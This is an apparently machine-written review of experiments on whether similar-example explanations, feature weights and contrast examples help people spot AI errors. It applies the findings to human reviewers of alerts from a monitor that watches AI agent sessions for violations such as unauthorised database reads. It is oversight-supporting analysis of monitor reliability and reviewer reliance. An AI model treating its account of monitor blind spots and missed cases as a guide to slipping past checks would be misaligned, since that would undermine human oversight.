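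Participants also used their knowledge of the features to find fault with an explanation. With feature weights, they judged whether a number was too large or too small. People rarely know how much age should count towards income, and some rejected correct predictions because they disagreed with a single weight. They also reasoned about combinations of features, such as what an associate degree means at a certain age, which a list of separate weights can't show. With examples, they judged whether the neighbours were really similar and whether the differences mattered. Sometimes they learned from the neighbours what to look for. One participant noticed that a biography the AI had labelled "teacher" mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, as did both neighbours. Both neighbours were professors, and the participant correctly overruled the AI.

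The third route was evidence that the AI was unreliable on items of this kind. The examples made this evidence easy to see because they showed the AI's prediction for each neighbour next to the true answer.

People without a firm view tended to follow the AI. In eight income decisions with feature weights, participants switched from an answer they had got right alone to the AI's wrong prediction. In five of the eight, they said they had little idea of the answer and deferred to the AI. Participants also switched from a right answer to a wrong one in ten biography decisions, and in four of those they disagreed with the highlighted words but followed the AI anyway.

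### When the AI had erred on both neighbours

For example, if both of the pharmacy technician's neighbours had actually earned more than $50,000, the AI would still predict "below" for all three people. A participant who also guessed "below" would see that the AI was wrong about both neighbours, and could then look for something that sets the technician apart from them. One neighbour has the same occupation as the technician, and both work the same hours in the same state as the technician. If there is no relevant difference, the AI has probably made the same mistake about the technician, and "above" becomes the better answer.

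The published counts show how informative the AI's record on the neighbours was. The table combines both tasks.

| AI's record on the two neighbours | Decisions | AI wrong on the present item | Participant right when AI was wrong | Participant right when AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 23 | 23 (100%) | 20 of 23 | No such items |
| Wrong on one | 59 | 22 (37%) | 5 of 22 | 27 of 37 |
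| Right on both | 126 | 33 (26%) | 9 of 33 | 87 of 93 |

On 23 items, the AI had been wrong on both neighbours. It was also wrong on each of these items, but participants nearly always gave the right answer, compared with 15 of the 23 when they worked alone. On the AI's other 55 errors, participants gave 23 right answers alone and 14 (25%) with the AI and examples, close to the 21% they managed with feature weights. Similar examples therefore protected people from the AI's errors mainly where the display also showed its earlier mistakes.

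A pair with one mistake did not indicate whether the AI was right about the item. The AI was wrong on 37% of those items, almost exactly its error rate across the experiment.

On the income items, a simple rule of following the AI except when it had erred on both neighbours would have been right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the participants. An organisation with records of the AI's past errors could let software apply this rule and keep reviewers for the errors it misses, but examples helped least with those errors.

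Feature weights could also warn participants that the AI might be wrong, because the weights for and against a prediction sometimes nearly cancelled out, but participants seldom noticed. Using a cut-off they chose for the analysis, Chen and colleagues found that the weights nearly balanced in 41 of the 78 decisions where the AI was wrong and in only 23 of the 130 where it was right. Yet participants gave the right answer on just 9 of those 41 errors. To use this warning, a person has to add up many bars or shades of colour in each direction and compare the totals, whereas a person shown two similar examples can see at a glance that both predictions differ from the true answers.

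### When examples did worse than feature weights

When the AI was right and participants had first been wrong, they corrected themselves more often with feature weights than with examples. On incomes, they switched to the right answer 71% of the time with feature weights and 67% with examples. On professions, the figures were 72% and 58%. Each percentage is based on 17 to 24 decisions, so the differences could easily be due to chance, but the recordings suggest a reason for them. People who corrected themselves with feature weights had either found nothing to object to or admitted that they had no firm view. They deferred to the AI, as they also did when it was wrong.

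With examples, participants corrected themselves in 21 of 27 decisions when the AI had been right about both neighbours, but in 5 of 15 when it had been right about only one. Those 15 included six decisions in the income task, and participants kept their wrong answer in all six. A single past mistake was no evidence of whether the AI was right this time, but it may have given people a reason to keep the answer they already preferred. In a review tool, this kind of underreliance would lead a reviewer to dismiss a true alert because the monitor was wrong about one of two similar items.

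Examples did better when the participant's first answer was right. No one shown examples abandoned a right answer that the AI also gave, while participants shown feature weights abandoned six such answers.

### How far the result carries

Chen and colleagues recruited through Twitter and the message boards of a large technology company. Almost three quarters of the participants had graduate degrees, and 42% called themselves experts in machine learning. People with that background may find it easier to see what two wrong predictions imply. Chen and colleagues expected examples to help most when people knew little about the task, and noted that the five participants who scored lowest unaided improved from 43.8% to 52.5%. But people chosen for low scores tend to improve on a second attempt anyway, and these five gained no more than the average participant.

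Thinking aloud probably made participants more careful than a reviewer with a long queue would be. Participants had also judged every item alone first, whereas alert reviewers usually see the monitor's verdict first. Judging alone may have strengthened participants' own views, although they often didn't recognise the repeated items.

No group saw the AI's predictions without an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feature weights from the effect of the prediction itself. The comparison between formats is also confounded, because only the examples included information about the AI's record, in the form of two true answers and two past predictions. An earlier trial by Wang and Yin found no advantage for examples over feature scores, but Chen and colleagues point out that this trial used only examples that the model had classified correctly.

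The results also depend on the AI's error rate. On new data, the income model was right 80.8% of the time and the professions model 75.4%, far above the 62.5% that participants experienced. If participants had behaved the same way at those higher rates, their accuracy with examples would have been about 80.7% on incomes and 75.8% on professions, and complementary performance would have almost disappeared. Accuracy would still have been higher with examples than with feature weights, by about eight percentage points on incomes and three on professions.

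*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) partially replicated the study with language models in place of people. It rebuilt the income task and gave it to 14 models under the same three conditions, with 416 answers per condition. People had done best with examples, second best with no AI, and worst with feature weights. Four models matched this ranking exactly. All 14 models' rankings correlated positively with it, which with three conditions is possible only if examples scored above feature weights. For six of the models, however, the uncertainty was large enough to include the opposite result. On professions, the models did so well unaided that explanations had little room to help. The income result suggests that the two examples held more usable information than the weights. It is weaker evidence about people, who may overlook information that a language model reads in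 full.

The best format may also depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations written by a language model led to the best performance on logical reasoning problems.

### Showing the past verdict beside the true outcome

Many precedent displays would show only how each past case ended. On the Dutch bank's map, for example, the colour of a past transaction showed whether it was fraudulent but not whether the model had flagged it. The income experiment suggests that such a display omits the most useful information.

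Suppose a reviewer gets an alert about an agent that read a customer database, and the tool shows two similar past sessions that careful review found harmless. If the monitor flagged both, it tends to raise false alarms about sessions like these, and the new alert may be another false alarm. If it cleared both, the reviewer should look for what is different about the new session, because the difference may be a real violation. The reviewer can't tell which situation applies if the tool shows only that the past sessions were harmless.

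The distinction disappears if the archive contains only past alerts, because the monitor flagged all of them. It becomes useful once the archive includes sessions that the monitor cleared and auditors checked, or the verdicts include a severity that may have been too high or too low.

A high rate of false alarms also makes past mistakes less informative. In the earlier example of 244 alerts, 82% were false, so the monitor would have been wrong on both of two randomly chosen past alerts about two thirds of the time, whatever the present alert was like. To be useful, the search would have to find neighbours that share the cause of the mistake. Among cleared sessions, the difficulty is that mistakes are rare. The strong signal never appeared in 130 decisions where the AI was right, but its true rate in such decisions could still be about 2%. Among 9,756 cleared sessions with 5 missed cases,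 that rate would produce nearly 200 false warnings.

The record should contain the verdict the monitor gave before anyone knew the outcome. Chen and colleagues took their similar examples from the model's training data. Models usually make fewer mistakes on that data than on new items, so a tool that copied this method could make a monitor look more reliable than it is. Recording the monitor's version would also help, because an update may have fixed an old mistake.

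In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 18 people a chart of the AI's and their own performance over time while they answered questions about meals for people with diabetes. The gain in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.092), but a group this small could not reliably have shown a modest effect. Reviewers can use a chart like this to judge how often to doubt the AI, but not which of its answers to doubt, so an overall score is no substitute for a record on similar items.

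How the software chooses the neighbours also matters. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), non-experts gave a model's wrong answers lower correctness ratings when the examples were typical of their class than when they were the nearest items (2.49 against 2.83). They rated its right answers about the same in both cases. Some participants in the income and biography tasks asked for contrast examples, and others wanted the display to highlight differences between the item and its neighbours.

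Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which display to build. Eleven of the 26 participants preferred feature weights, ten preferred examples, and five had no preference. Those who preferred feature weights often found them quicker to take in, but seven of the eleven were more accurate with examples.

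## Other trials of examples against feature scores

Other trials have mostly failed to reproduce the advantage that Chen and colleagues found for examples. Most of that advantage came from showing people where the AI had been wrong on similar items, which none of the other trials comparing examples with feature scores did.

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, ran randomised experiments in which people judged either whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years or which type of tree mainly covered a patch of forest. The explanations were two kinds of feature score, the item's nearest neighbours, and counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an item that the AI would judge differently. Scores for each feature's contribution did best at helping people understand the AI, notice its uncertainty and trust it to the right degree on the reoffending task, where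 most people have some idea of what matters. On the forest task, which few people know much about, many of the explanations achieved none of these aims.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) summarises the experiments as finding that feature scores helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, and that examples did not. But because Wang and Yin had left out examples that the model misclassified, participants who looked at the neighbours saw only cases the AI had got right, even when it was wrong about the item under review.

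### Bird photographs without labels

Casolin and colleagues ran a trial with 274 people, mostly psychology students and online workers. Participants named the species of bird in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. They gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. One group saw only the suggestion. The other groups also saw either SHAP highlights on the photograph, two similar photographs, or two similar photographs with highlights. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 birds, and participants knew only that it was about as accurate as an average person.

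The software picked the two photographs from the AI's training data that the AI's neural network represented most similarly to the bird in question. Casolin and colleagues left out the species names and the AI's past predictions because highlights don't include them, and they wanted to compare the formats on equal terms.

The table's first percentage column covers cases where the participant's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and the second covers the reverse. Sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) are calculated from these two averages, counting a switch to correct advice as a hit. Both measures are rough, partly because Casolin and colleagues entered 50% for any participant who had no cases of the relevant kind.

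| What participants saw | Switched to the right answer | Kept their right answer | d' | c | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 41.1% | 88.8% | 0.99 | 0.72 | 66.9% |
| Suggestion and highlights | 33.1% | 83.7% | 0.55 | 0.71 | 65.5% |
| Suggestion and examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 0.79 | 0.42 | 65.4% |
| Suggestion and both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 0.61 | 0.30 | 63.4% |

Examples made people readier to take the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Taken together, the two groups with examples accepted right advice more often than the group with highlights alone (99% interval for the difference, 0.3 to 32.9 percentage points). They also gave up right answers of their own more often than people who saw only the suggestion (95% interval, 1.0 to 24.6 points), though not significantly more often than people with highlights alone. d' was higher with examples than with highlights,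 but highest with no explanation. These differences appeared only among people who had done at least as well as the AI when working without it, which is a concern if the reviewers are experienced.

The photographs may have misled people because of how the software chose them. It picked photographs that the AI rated as similar to the bird in question, and for 10 of the 12 birds, both showed the species that the AI had suggested. When the AI was wrong, the participant therefore usually saw two photographs that appeared to support its mistake.

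In a second task, participants saw the explanation for a new photograph and guessed what the AI would suggest. When the AI was wrong and both neighbours matched its suggestion, participants guessed correctly 34 percentage points more often with examples than with highlights alone. Examples helped them predict the AI's suggestion, but in the main task did not help them judge whether the suggestion was right.

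*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier stock-trading trial. When the AI was confident but wrong, people followed it more often if they were shown examples than if they were shown feature scores or rules.

### Loan applications with the AI's own predictions

In a new trial, Cau and Spano asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, after eight practice applications with feedback. One group worked without the AI. The other five saw its prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four of those five also saw an explanation, each in a different format: SHAP scores, an if-then rule, examples or counterfactuals.

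The examples were the three most similar applications in the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction for each. The display highlighted where they differed from the new application. Each application had 11 attributes, so comparing all four in full meant reading 44 values. Participants could check whether the AI treated similar applicants alike, but they couldn't check whether its predictions were correct, because the display didn't show whether the past applications had deserved approval.

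Examples had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or how difficult people found the task. Feature scores multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 1.4, but this result (p = 0.035) missed the threshold of 0.01 that Cau and Spano had set because they were testing several hypotheses.

The choice of loans made the task unusually hard. Cau and Spano's figures for each loan imply that, averaged over all the formats, participants agreed with 69% of the AI's right predictions and 77% of its wrong ones. They were right about 52% of the time, although copying the AI would have made them right 62.5% of the time. The confidence scores probably misled them, because the AI was right on only two of the four loans where its confidence was high, but on three of the four where it was low. Participants agreed with 84% of the high-confidence predictions and 61% of the low-confidence ones. Any benefit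 from the examples had to overcome the effect of these misleading scores.

Counterfactuals, here three invented applications for each real one, showed more promise. Cau and Spano conclude that they increased reliance on right predictions, but their accuracy model suggests that the gain came from catching the AI's errors. In that model, counterfactuals multiply the odds of a right decision by about 2.4 on loans that the AI got wrong and leave them almost unchanged on loans that it got right. The task had two possible answers, so being right when the AI was wrong meant rejecting its prediction.

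This analysis was exploratory and covered only three AI errors, and participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature scores. The result is still relevant to precedents because a counterfactual works somewhat like a contrast example. But the counterfactuals were invented applications with no true outcome, so they show only where the AI's decision changes.

### Missing information and unused information

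A format can fail because it contains nothing useful, or because people don't use what it contains. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to tell these apart. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of evidence goes with each outcome, and who always chooses the action with the best expected score. With evidence V, this person's average score is

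R(V) = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

Here s is the truth, a is the action, and u(a, s) is the score for taking that action when that is the truth. The inner part finds the best action for one piece of evidence, and the outer part averages over all the evidence that might turn up. The value of adding an explanation Z is the best score with it minus the best score without it:

value of Z = R(V and Z) − R(V)

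Suppose 40 of every 100 alerts are violations and 60 are false alarms, and each right decision scores one point. With no other evidence, the best policy is to dismiss everything, which scores 60. Suppose a tool then shows one past alert with each new one, and reviewers had upheld that past alert in 30 of the 40 violations and 15 of the 60 false alarms. The ideal reviewer copies the precedent's outcome and gets 30 violations and 45 false alarms right, for a score of 75, which is 15 points higher than without the precedent.

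Suppose real reviewers score 58 without the precedents and 62 with them. The precedents added 4 points but could have added another 13, so better training or a clearer layout might help. By contrast, a bar chart that ranks "password" first for nine in ten violations and also for nine in ten false alarms doesn't separate the two groups, so its value is zero and training wouldn't help.

The value of precedents also depends on the penalty for each kind of error. If a reviewer loses five points for dismissing a violation and one point for upholding a false alarm, the best policy without precedents is to uphold every alert, which loses 60 points. Among the 55 alerts whose precedent was dismissed, 10 are violations, so dismissing all 55 would lose 50 points and upholding them would lose 45. The ideal reviewer therefore still upholds every alert, and the same precedents now have no value because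 they never change a decision.

Hullman and colleagues prove that, under this formula, an explanation computed entirely from the item and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. A feature score, for instance, can only help real people who find the item hard to read or who weigh the evidence badly. In the example above, a precedent would have no value for an ideal reviewer whose file already contained a document that settled the case, but it could help a hurried reviewer who skipped that document.

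Hullman and colleagues therefore separate three quantities:

- The theoretic value is how much an ideal decision-maker gains from the item's features compared with knowing only the base rates. It limits how much an explanation can help someone who already does at least as well as the base rates allow.
- The potential complementary value is what the features would add for an ideal decision-maker who already has people's own judgments.
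- The behavioural value is the gain that a trial measures in real people, and it can be negative.

In their example of estimating house prices, knowing a house's features cuts the ideal decision-maker's average error by 24.2 percentage points. If the decision-maker also has people's estimates, the features cut it by only 9 points, because people had already used much of the information in them.

Unlike feature scores, recorded outcomes give reviewers evidence about frequencies they don't know, because each adjudicated label is a small sample. The ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an archive of past cases, but only because the theory assumes that this person already knows every relevant frequency. Hullman and colleagues note that someone with no prior knowledge of a task has no basis for judging an explanation unless it directly contains information about the truth. This fits Wang and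 Yin's result for forest cover. It also suggests that removing the outcomes from examples removes what an inexperienced reviewer most needs.

### Genuine and fake hotel reviews

Hullman and colleagues applied their framework to data from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). The experiment used hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half invented by paid online workers. People are right about 50% of the time unaided, but Lai and Tan's simple word-based model was right 87% of the time. A separate group of 80 people used each format, and each person judged 20 reviews.

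One group saw the two most similar reviews in the model's training data, one genuine and one fake, without the model's verdict. Other groups saw highlighted words, also without a verdict. Explanations alone improved accuracy only slightly. The examples may have helped little because every participant in that group saw one review of each kind, so the labels alone could not indicate whether the new review was fake. Participants had to decide which of the two it resembled more, which is nearly the same judgment they were already bad at.

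Showing the model's verdict helped much more. An ideal decision-maker with no evidence would score 50%, and one who copied every verdict would score 87%, so the verdict could add 37 points. People who saw it scored a little over 60%, so they gained only about a third of what they could have gained by copying it. People scored nearly 75% when Lai and Tan also told them that the model was 87% accurate.

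Adding explanations to the verdict raised participants' accuracy about as much as stating the model's accuracy did. This gain is hard to interpret because, when a model is far better than its users, any display that makes it look competent will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them spot errors. However, participants trusted right verdicts somewhat more than wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent.

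In their reanalysis, Hullman and colleagues wanted to estimate how much an ideal reader could learn from similar reviews, a heatmap of the most heavily weighted words, and a heatmap of random words. This is difficult with text because nearly every review is unique, so an ideal reader who had memorised the data would appear to be right every time. They therefore grouped similar reviews and accepted a grouping only if the reader's score was less than one percentage point lower on data held back for checking.

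They also had to rebuild the explanations, because the dataset did not include the ones participants saw. For each review, they took the nearest review with the same predicted label and the nearest with a different predicted label. Lai and Tan's participants had seen one review that was actually genuine and one that was actually fake, so the rebuilt pair could differ from the original where the model had mislabelled a neighbour. The reanalysis is therefore better evidence about heatmaps than about the examples in the original experiment.

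### Why the trials disagree

The table sets these trials beside the one on incomes and professions.

| Trial | Task and participants | What each example showed | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Incomes and professions, 26 people | The AI's past prediction and the true answer | Same accuracy as with feature weights | 34 of 78 right, against 16 of 78 with feature weights |
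| Wang and Yin | Reoffending and forest cover | Only items that the AI had classified correctly | Feature scores helped people accept predictions, examples did not | Feature scores helped people reject predictions, examples did not |
| Casolin and colleagues | Bird species, 274 people | A photograph with no label | 49% of wrong first answers corrected, against 33% with highlights | 79% of right first answers kept, against 84% with highlights (not significant) |
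| Cau and Spano | Loan applications, 288 people | The AI's past prediction, without the true outcome | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
| Lai and Tan | Hotel reviews, 80 people per format | One genuine and one fake review | No verdict shown with examples alone | No verdict shown with examples alone |

The most plausible explanation for the disagreement is that Chen and colleagues' participants could see that the AI had misjudged a similar item. Participants in the bird and loan trials could not see this, because the display lacked the true outcome, and Wang and Yin had excluded the AI's mistakes. But the trials differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

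The trials differed in how much attention people paid. Chen and colleagues' participants thought aloud, and Casolin and colleagues question whether people would study examples closely enough without doing so. In the bird trial and in Chen and colleagues' study, people also answered alone before they saw the AI's advice, whereas the people assessing loan applications saw everything at once. Prior knowledge varied too. The loan participants rated their experience of such decisions at 1.8 out of 5, and may not have known which differences between two applications mattered.

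A less obvious weakness is that both trials used few items. Everyone in the loan trial judged the same eight applications, of which the AI got three wrong, and everyone in the bird trial judged the same 12 photographs, of which it got five wrong. If the neighbours of those few errors happened to be unhelpful, recruiting more people would not have revealed it. A trial of precedents needs many different errors as well as many reviewers.

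A direct test would show every group the same neighbours and change only the labels. One group would see no labels, another the true outcomes, and a third the true outcomes with the AI's past verdicts. None of these trials did this, and none compared examples with written rationales or tested examples on professional reviewers with a queue in which violations are rare.

Examples might also gradually teach people to judge later items better on their own. The bird trial showed no sign of this. Over the 12 photographs, people shown examples got 58% of their first answers right, compared with 60% for people shown only the AI's suggestion. But 12 unlabelled pairs of photographs, without feedback, give people little to learn from. A fair test would give reviewers precedents with adjudicated labels for several weeks, then measure their decisions on new alerts without precedents.

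## Checking image labels with examples from one class or several

People who check image labels do much the same job as alert reviewers. An AI names what a photograph shows, and a person accepts or rejects the name. Researchers at Auburn University and their collaborators used this task in three studies of which examples a review tool should show. With bird and dog photographs, examples from the class the AI had predicted mostly made people more likely to accept its labels. Adding examples from rival classes made people more likely to reject the labels, which helps only if enough of them are wrong. None of the studies showed people the AI's past mistakes.

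### Heatmaps and neighbours on everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, recruited 320 people online. About half judged labels for photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, many of them everyday objects. The rest judged breed labels for photographs of dogs. Everyone saw the photograph and the AI's label and confidence. Before each question they saw a short definition of the label and three sample pictures, so even the group with no explanation knew roughly what the class looked like.

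Some groups also saw a feature-attribution heatmap over the picture. Another group saw the three photographs in the AI's training data most similar to it, all from the predicted class. On ImageNet, people were right 76.1% of the time with these photographs, 72.6% with GradCAM (a widely used heatmap method) and 72.4% with the confidence score alone. On dogs the order was reversed, with 57.2% for the similar photographs, 60.6% for GradCAM and 61.7% for the confidence score alone.

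The researchers had slightly altered a third of the pictures to make the AI fail. The table covers only the unaltered pictures, half of which had the right label. For sensitivity (d') and criterion (c), rejecting a wrong label counts as a hit, so a higher c means people were more willing to accept labels.

| Pictures and support | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
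| ImageNet, confidence only | 60.8% | 85.6% | 1.34 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet, GradCAM heatmap | 59.4% | 89.1% | 1.47 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, three neighbours | 63.3% | 89.3% | 1.58 | 0.45 |
| Dogs, confidence only | 41.7% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Dogs, GradCAM heatmap | 39.5% | 77.9% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Dogs, three neighbours | 33.0% | 79.6% | 0.39 | 0.63 |

Neighbours helped when people could see a difference between them and the picture. In one case the AI had labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the lorikeets beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. In pictures of dogs, the neighbours often belonged to a breed that looked almost identical to the correct one. People who didn't know the breeds saw three more dogs that looked like the first and accepted the label.

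Heatmaps usually highlighted the main object, whether the label was right or wrong. The researchers also tested a map from a program that marked the most prominent object and had no connection to the AI. People who saw this map were right 72.1% of the time on ImageNet, about the same as with GradCAM.

The result for dogs depends on how many labels are wrong. In the full collection of dog photographs, most of the AI's labels are right. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match that collection, people shown neighbours were the most accurate, at 82.9%. They beat a simple rule of accepting every label with a confidence of at least 50%, which would be right 81.1% of the time. People shown heatmaps or the confidence score alone did worse than the rule. Readiness to accept labels, which had lowered people's accuracy in the experiment, helped once most labels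 were right.

The study also tested 11 machine learning researchers on ImageNet. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps. Even if we treat every decision as independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The researchers were also experts in the explanation methods, not in the subjects of the photographs, so their results are weak evidence about experienced reviewers.

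### Bird labels that looked right

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested 355 people on photographs of 200 bird species. One group saw no examples beside the label. The other five groups each saw up to five training photographs of the predicted species, which the software found using one of three methods. The simplest compared whole images. The other two, EMD and CHM, started from the closest whole-image matches and re-ranked them by comparing small patches, such as one bird's head with another's. Some people saw boxes around the matching patches, and others saw the same kind of examples without them.

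Half of the labels were right, so each group's accuracy and overall acceptance rate determine the unpublished rates.

| Examples shown | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 89.9% | 1.05 | 0.75 | 65.5% |
| Whole-image neighbours | 33.2% | 96.3% | 1.35 | 1.11 | 64.8% |
| EMD neighbours | 35.4% | 92.9% | 1.09 | 0.92 | 64.1% |
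| EMD neighbours with boxes | 50.3% | 84.9% | 1.04 | 0.51 | 67.6% |
| CHM neighbours | 38.8% | 92.7% | 1.17 | 0.87 | 65.7% |
| CHM neighbours with boxes | 53.5% | 86.0% | 1.17 | 0.50 | 69.7% |

People shown whole-image neighbours accepted two thirds of the wrong labels. In one case, all four people shown these neighbours accepted the wrong label "olive-sided flycatcher", while all three shown CHM neighbours with boxes rejected it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that whole-image neighbours tend to fool people. But people shown these neighbours also accepted nearly every right label, and they were about as accurate as people who saw no examples. The neighbours made people more likely to accept a label, but there is no sign that they made people worse at telling right labels from wrong ones.

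Comparisons between the retrieval methods are imprecise, because each method was paired with a different classifier that made different mistakes. Comparing the same method with and without boxes is fairer. With both methods, boxes led people to reject about 15 percentage points more of the wrong labels and accept about 7 points fewer of the right ones, while d' hardly changed. Accuracy rose because people had been too trusting for a test in which half of the labels were wrong. The researchers suggest that people may have become doubtful when a box marked a piece of background.

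The 2022 study also repeated the task with ImageNet photographs, where the result conflicted with the 2021 one. People who saw no examples did best (81.6%), and those who saw whole-image neighbours did worst (75.8%). The 2021 comparison is more reliable on this point because every group in it judged labels from the same classifier.

### One photograph from each of five species

If all the examples come from one species, a person can't see whether other species look just as similar. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this in *PCNN* with probable-class nearest neighbours. The software takes the five species that the classifier ranks as most likely and shows the most similar training photograph from each, so four of the five photographs are contrast examples. In the paper's illustration, the AI has labelled a bird "Caspian tern", which looks convincing beside five photographs of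 Caspian terns. When the photographs show five different species instead, a person can see that several other labels are plausible too.

In the 2022 study, people shown whole-image neighbours accepted 81.5% of all bird labels and about 67% of the wrong ones. The paper, which motivates the method partly with this study, mistakenly cites 81.5% as the figure for wrong labels.

In the trial, 33 people saw five photographs of the predicted species, and 27 saw one photograph from each of the five most likely species. Each person judged 30 labels, about half of them wrong.

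| Photographs shown | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the predicted species | 22.28% (of 525) | 90.99% (of 465) | 0.58 | 1.05 | 54.6% |
| One from each of five species | 49.31% (of 404) | 79.78% (of 406) | 0.82 | 0.43 | 64.6% |

The two values of d' come from pooling each group's decisions. The false-alarm rate here is the share of right labels that people rejected, which was 9.01% in the first group and 20.22% in the second:

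d' (predicted species only) = z(0.2228) − z(0.0901) = −0.763 + 1.340 = 0.58

d' (five species) = z(0.4931) − z(0.2022) = −0.017 + 0.834 = 0.82

People who saw five species were better at telling right labels from wrong ones, but they were also much more willing to reject any label. If they had rejected only 9% of the right labels, as the first group did, a d' of 0.82 means they would have rejected about 30% of the wrong ones. So about 8 points of the 27-point rise in wrong labels rejected came from better discrimination, and 19 came from greater willingness to reject labels.

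The shift in criterion is far too large to be chance, but the gain in d', which is the smaller effect, is less certain. Even if every decision counts as independent, a rough 95% interval for that gain runs from −0.03 to 0.51.

The trial had no group without examples, so we can't tell whether examples from five species are better than no examples or only better than five photographs of the predicted species. The five-species display also often included the right answer. The labels came from an improved version of a bird classifier. When the original version was wrong, its five most likely species included the true one about 82% of the time. A monitor's verdict has only two possible outcomes, so a display with one upheld and one dismissed alert would always include the right answer.

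### When contrast examples pay

If both kinds of error cost the same, the benefit of the five-species display depends on p, the share of labels that are wrong. For each wrong label, the display adds 0.4931 − 0.2228 = 0.2703 correct decisions on average. For each right label, it loses 0.9099 − 0.7978 = 0.1121. The gain and the loss are equal when

0.2703 × p = 0.1121 × (1 − p)

p = 0.1121 / (0.1121 + 0.2703) = 0.293

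So the display helps only when more than about 29% of labels are wrong. About half the labels were wrong in the trial, but in normal use this classifier mislabels only about 11% of birds. If people had behaved the same way at that error rate, they would have been right about 83% of the time with photographs of the predicted species and 76% with photographs of five species. They would have been right 89% of the time if they had accepted every label without looking.

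Alert streams are often on the other side of the break-even point. In the earlier example, 199 of the 244 alerts (82%) were false alarms. At the bird trial's error rates, switching to contrast examples would lead reviewers to dismiss about 54 more false alarms and 5 more real violations. That is an improvement if accepting a false alarm is as bad as dismissing a real violation.

Usually they aren't. If rejecting a right verdict is k times as bad as accepting a wrong one, the break-even share becomes

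p = 0.1121k / (0.1121k + 0.2703)

For the 244 alerts, contrast examples do more good than harm as long as dismissing a real violation is less than about 11 times as bad as upholding a false alarm. If it is 20 times as bad, the break-even share is 89%, and contrast examples would do more harm than good even in this stream.

Audits of cleared items are the opposite case, because nearly all of the monitor's verdicts there are right. In the example, 5 of the 9,756 cleared sessions were missed cases. If auditors read all the cleared sessions, contrast examples would help them catch about 1.4 more of the missed cases, but would also lead them to wrongly challenge about 1,090 more harmless sessions. That might be acceptable if each challenge only triggered a quick second look, but not if it started an investigation.

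These figures assume alert reviewers would behave like the volunteers in the bird trial, which is unlikely. Reviewers with the volunteers' error rates would judge 55% of the 244 alerts correctly if they saw contrast examples and 35% if they didn't, but dismissing every alert would be correct 82% of the time. People who see false alarms all day would probably already be more suspicious of alerts, so contrast examples would help them less. An organisation would need to measure the four rates on its own alerts, with its own reviewers, before using the formula.

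### Typical examples of the predicted class

Another approach shows only typical examples from the predicted class. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, described earlier, typical examples lowered people's ratings of wrong labels but not of right ones, so they seem to avoid the main drawback of the five-species display.

The 98 participants judged handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that they were unlikely to know. For each digit, the software builds a prototype by taking the median of every pixel across that digit's training images. It then looks for training images that match the prototype in the regions that matter most to the classifier. A nearest-neighbour search instead finds the members of the predicted class that look most like the item. When the label is wrong, these may be unusual examples of that class.

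People shown typical examples judged 70% of labels correctly, compared with 65% for people shown the nearest examples. They were also faster, taking 12.9 seconds per item instead of 15.7. Trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two groups.

This suggests showing alert reviewers a typical violation of the rule beside the most similar past case. If the new alert looks nothing like the typical violation, the reviewer has a reason to check it more carefully. The approach depends on violations having a typical form, as digits do, and many kinds of agent misconduct may not have one.

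### Errors that look more correct

Showing people similar training images can make an AI's mistake seem less wrong, even when they still recognise it as a mistake. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, ran two experiments with a total of 349 people, using ordinary handwritten digits that an AI had sometimes misread. One group saw the three training images closest to the digit. If the AI had taken a 6 for a 0, for example, these were zeros that looked like sixes. The other group saw three unrelated digits with their labels. Everyone rated how correct the AI's answer was, from 1 to 5.

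People who saw the neighbours rated the errors as slightly more correct (1.82 versus 1.62 in the first experiment and 1.40 versus 1.24 in the second). Ratings of right answers did not differ reliably. The neighbours showed people why the AI had made the mistake, which may have made it seem more excusable. However, when asked separately how reasonable the answers were, people who saw the neighbours did not rate the errors clearly differently. The correctness ratings were also low enough that people still considered the answers wrong, so few would have accepted an error because of the neighbours.

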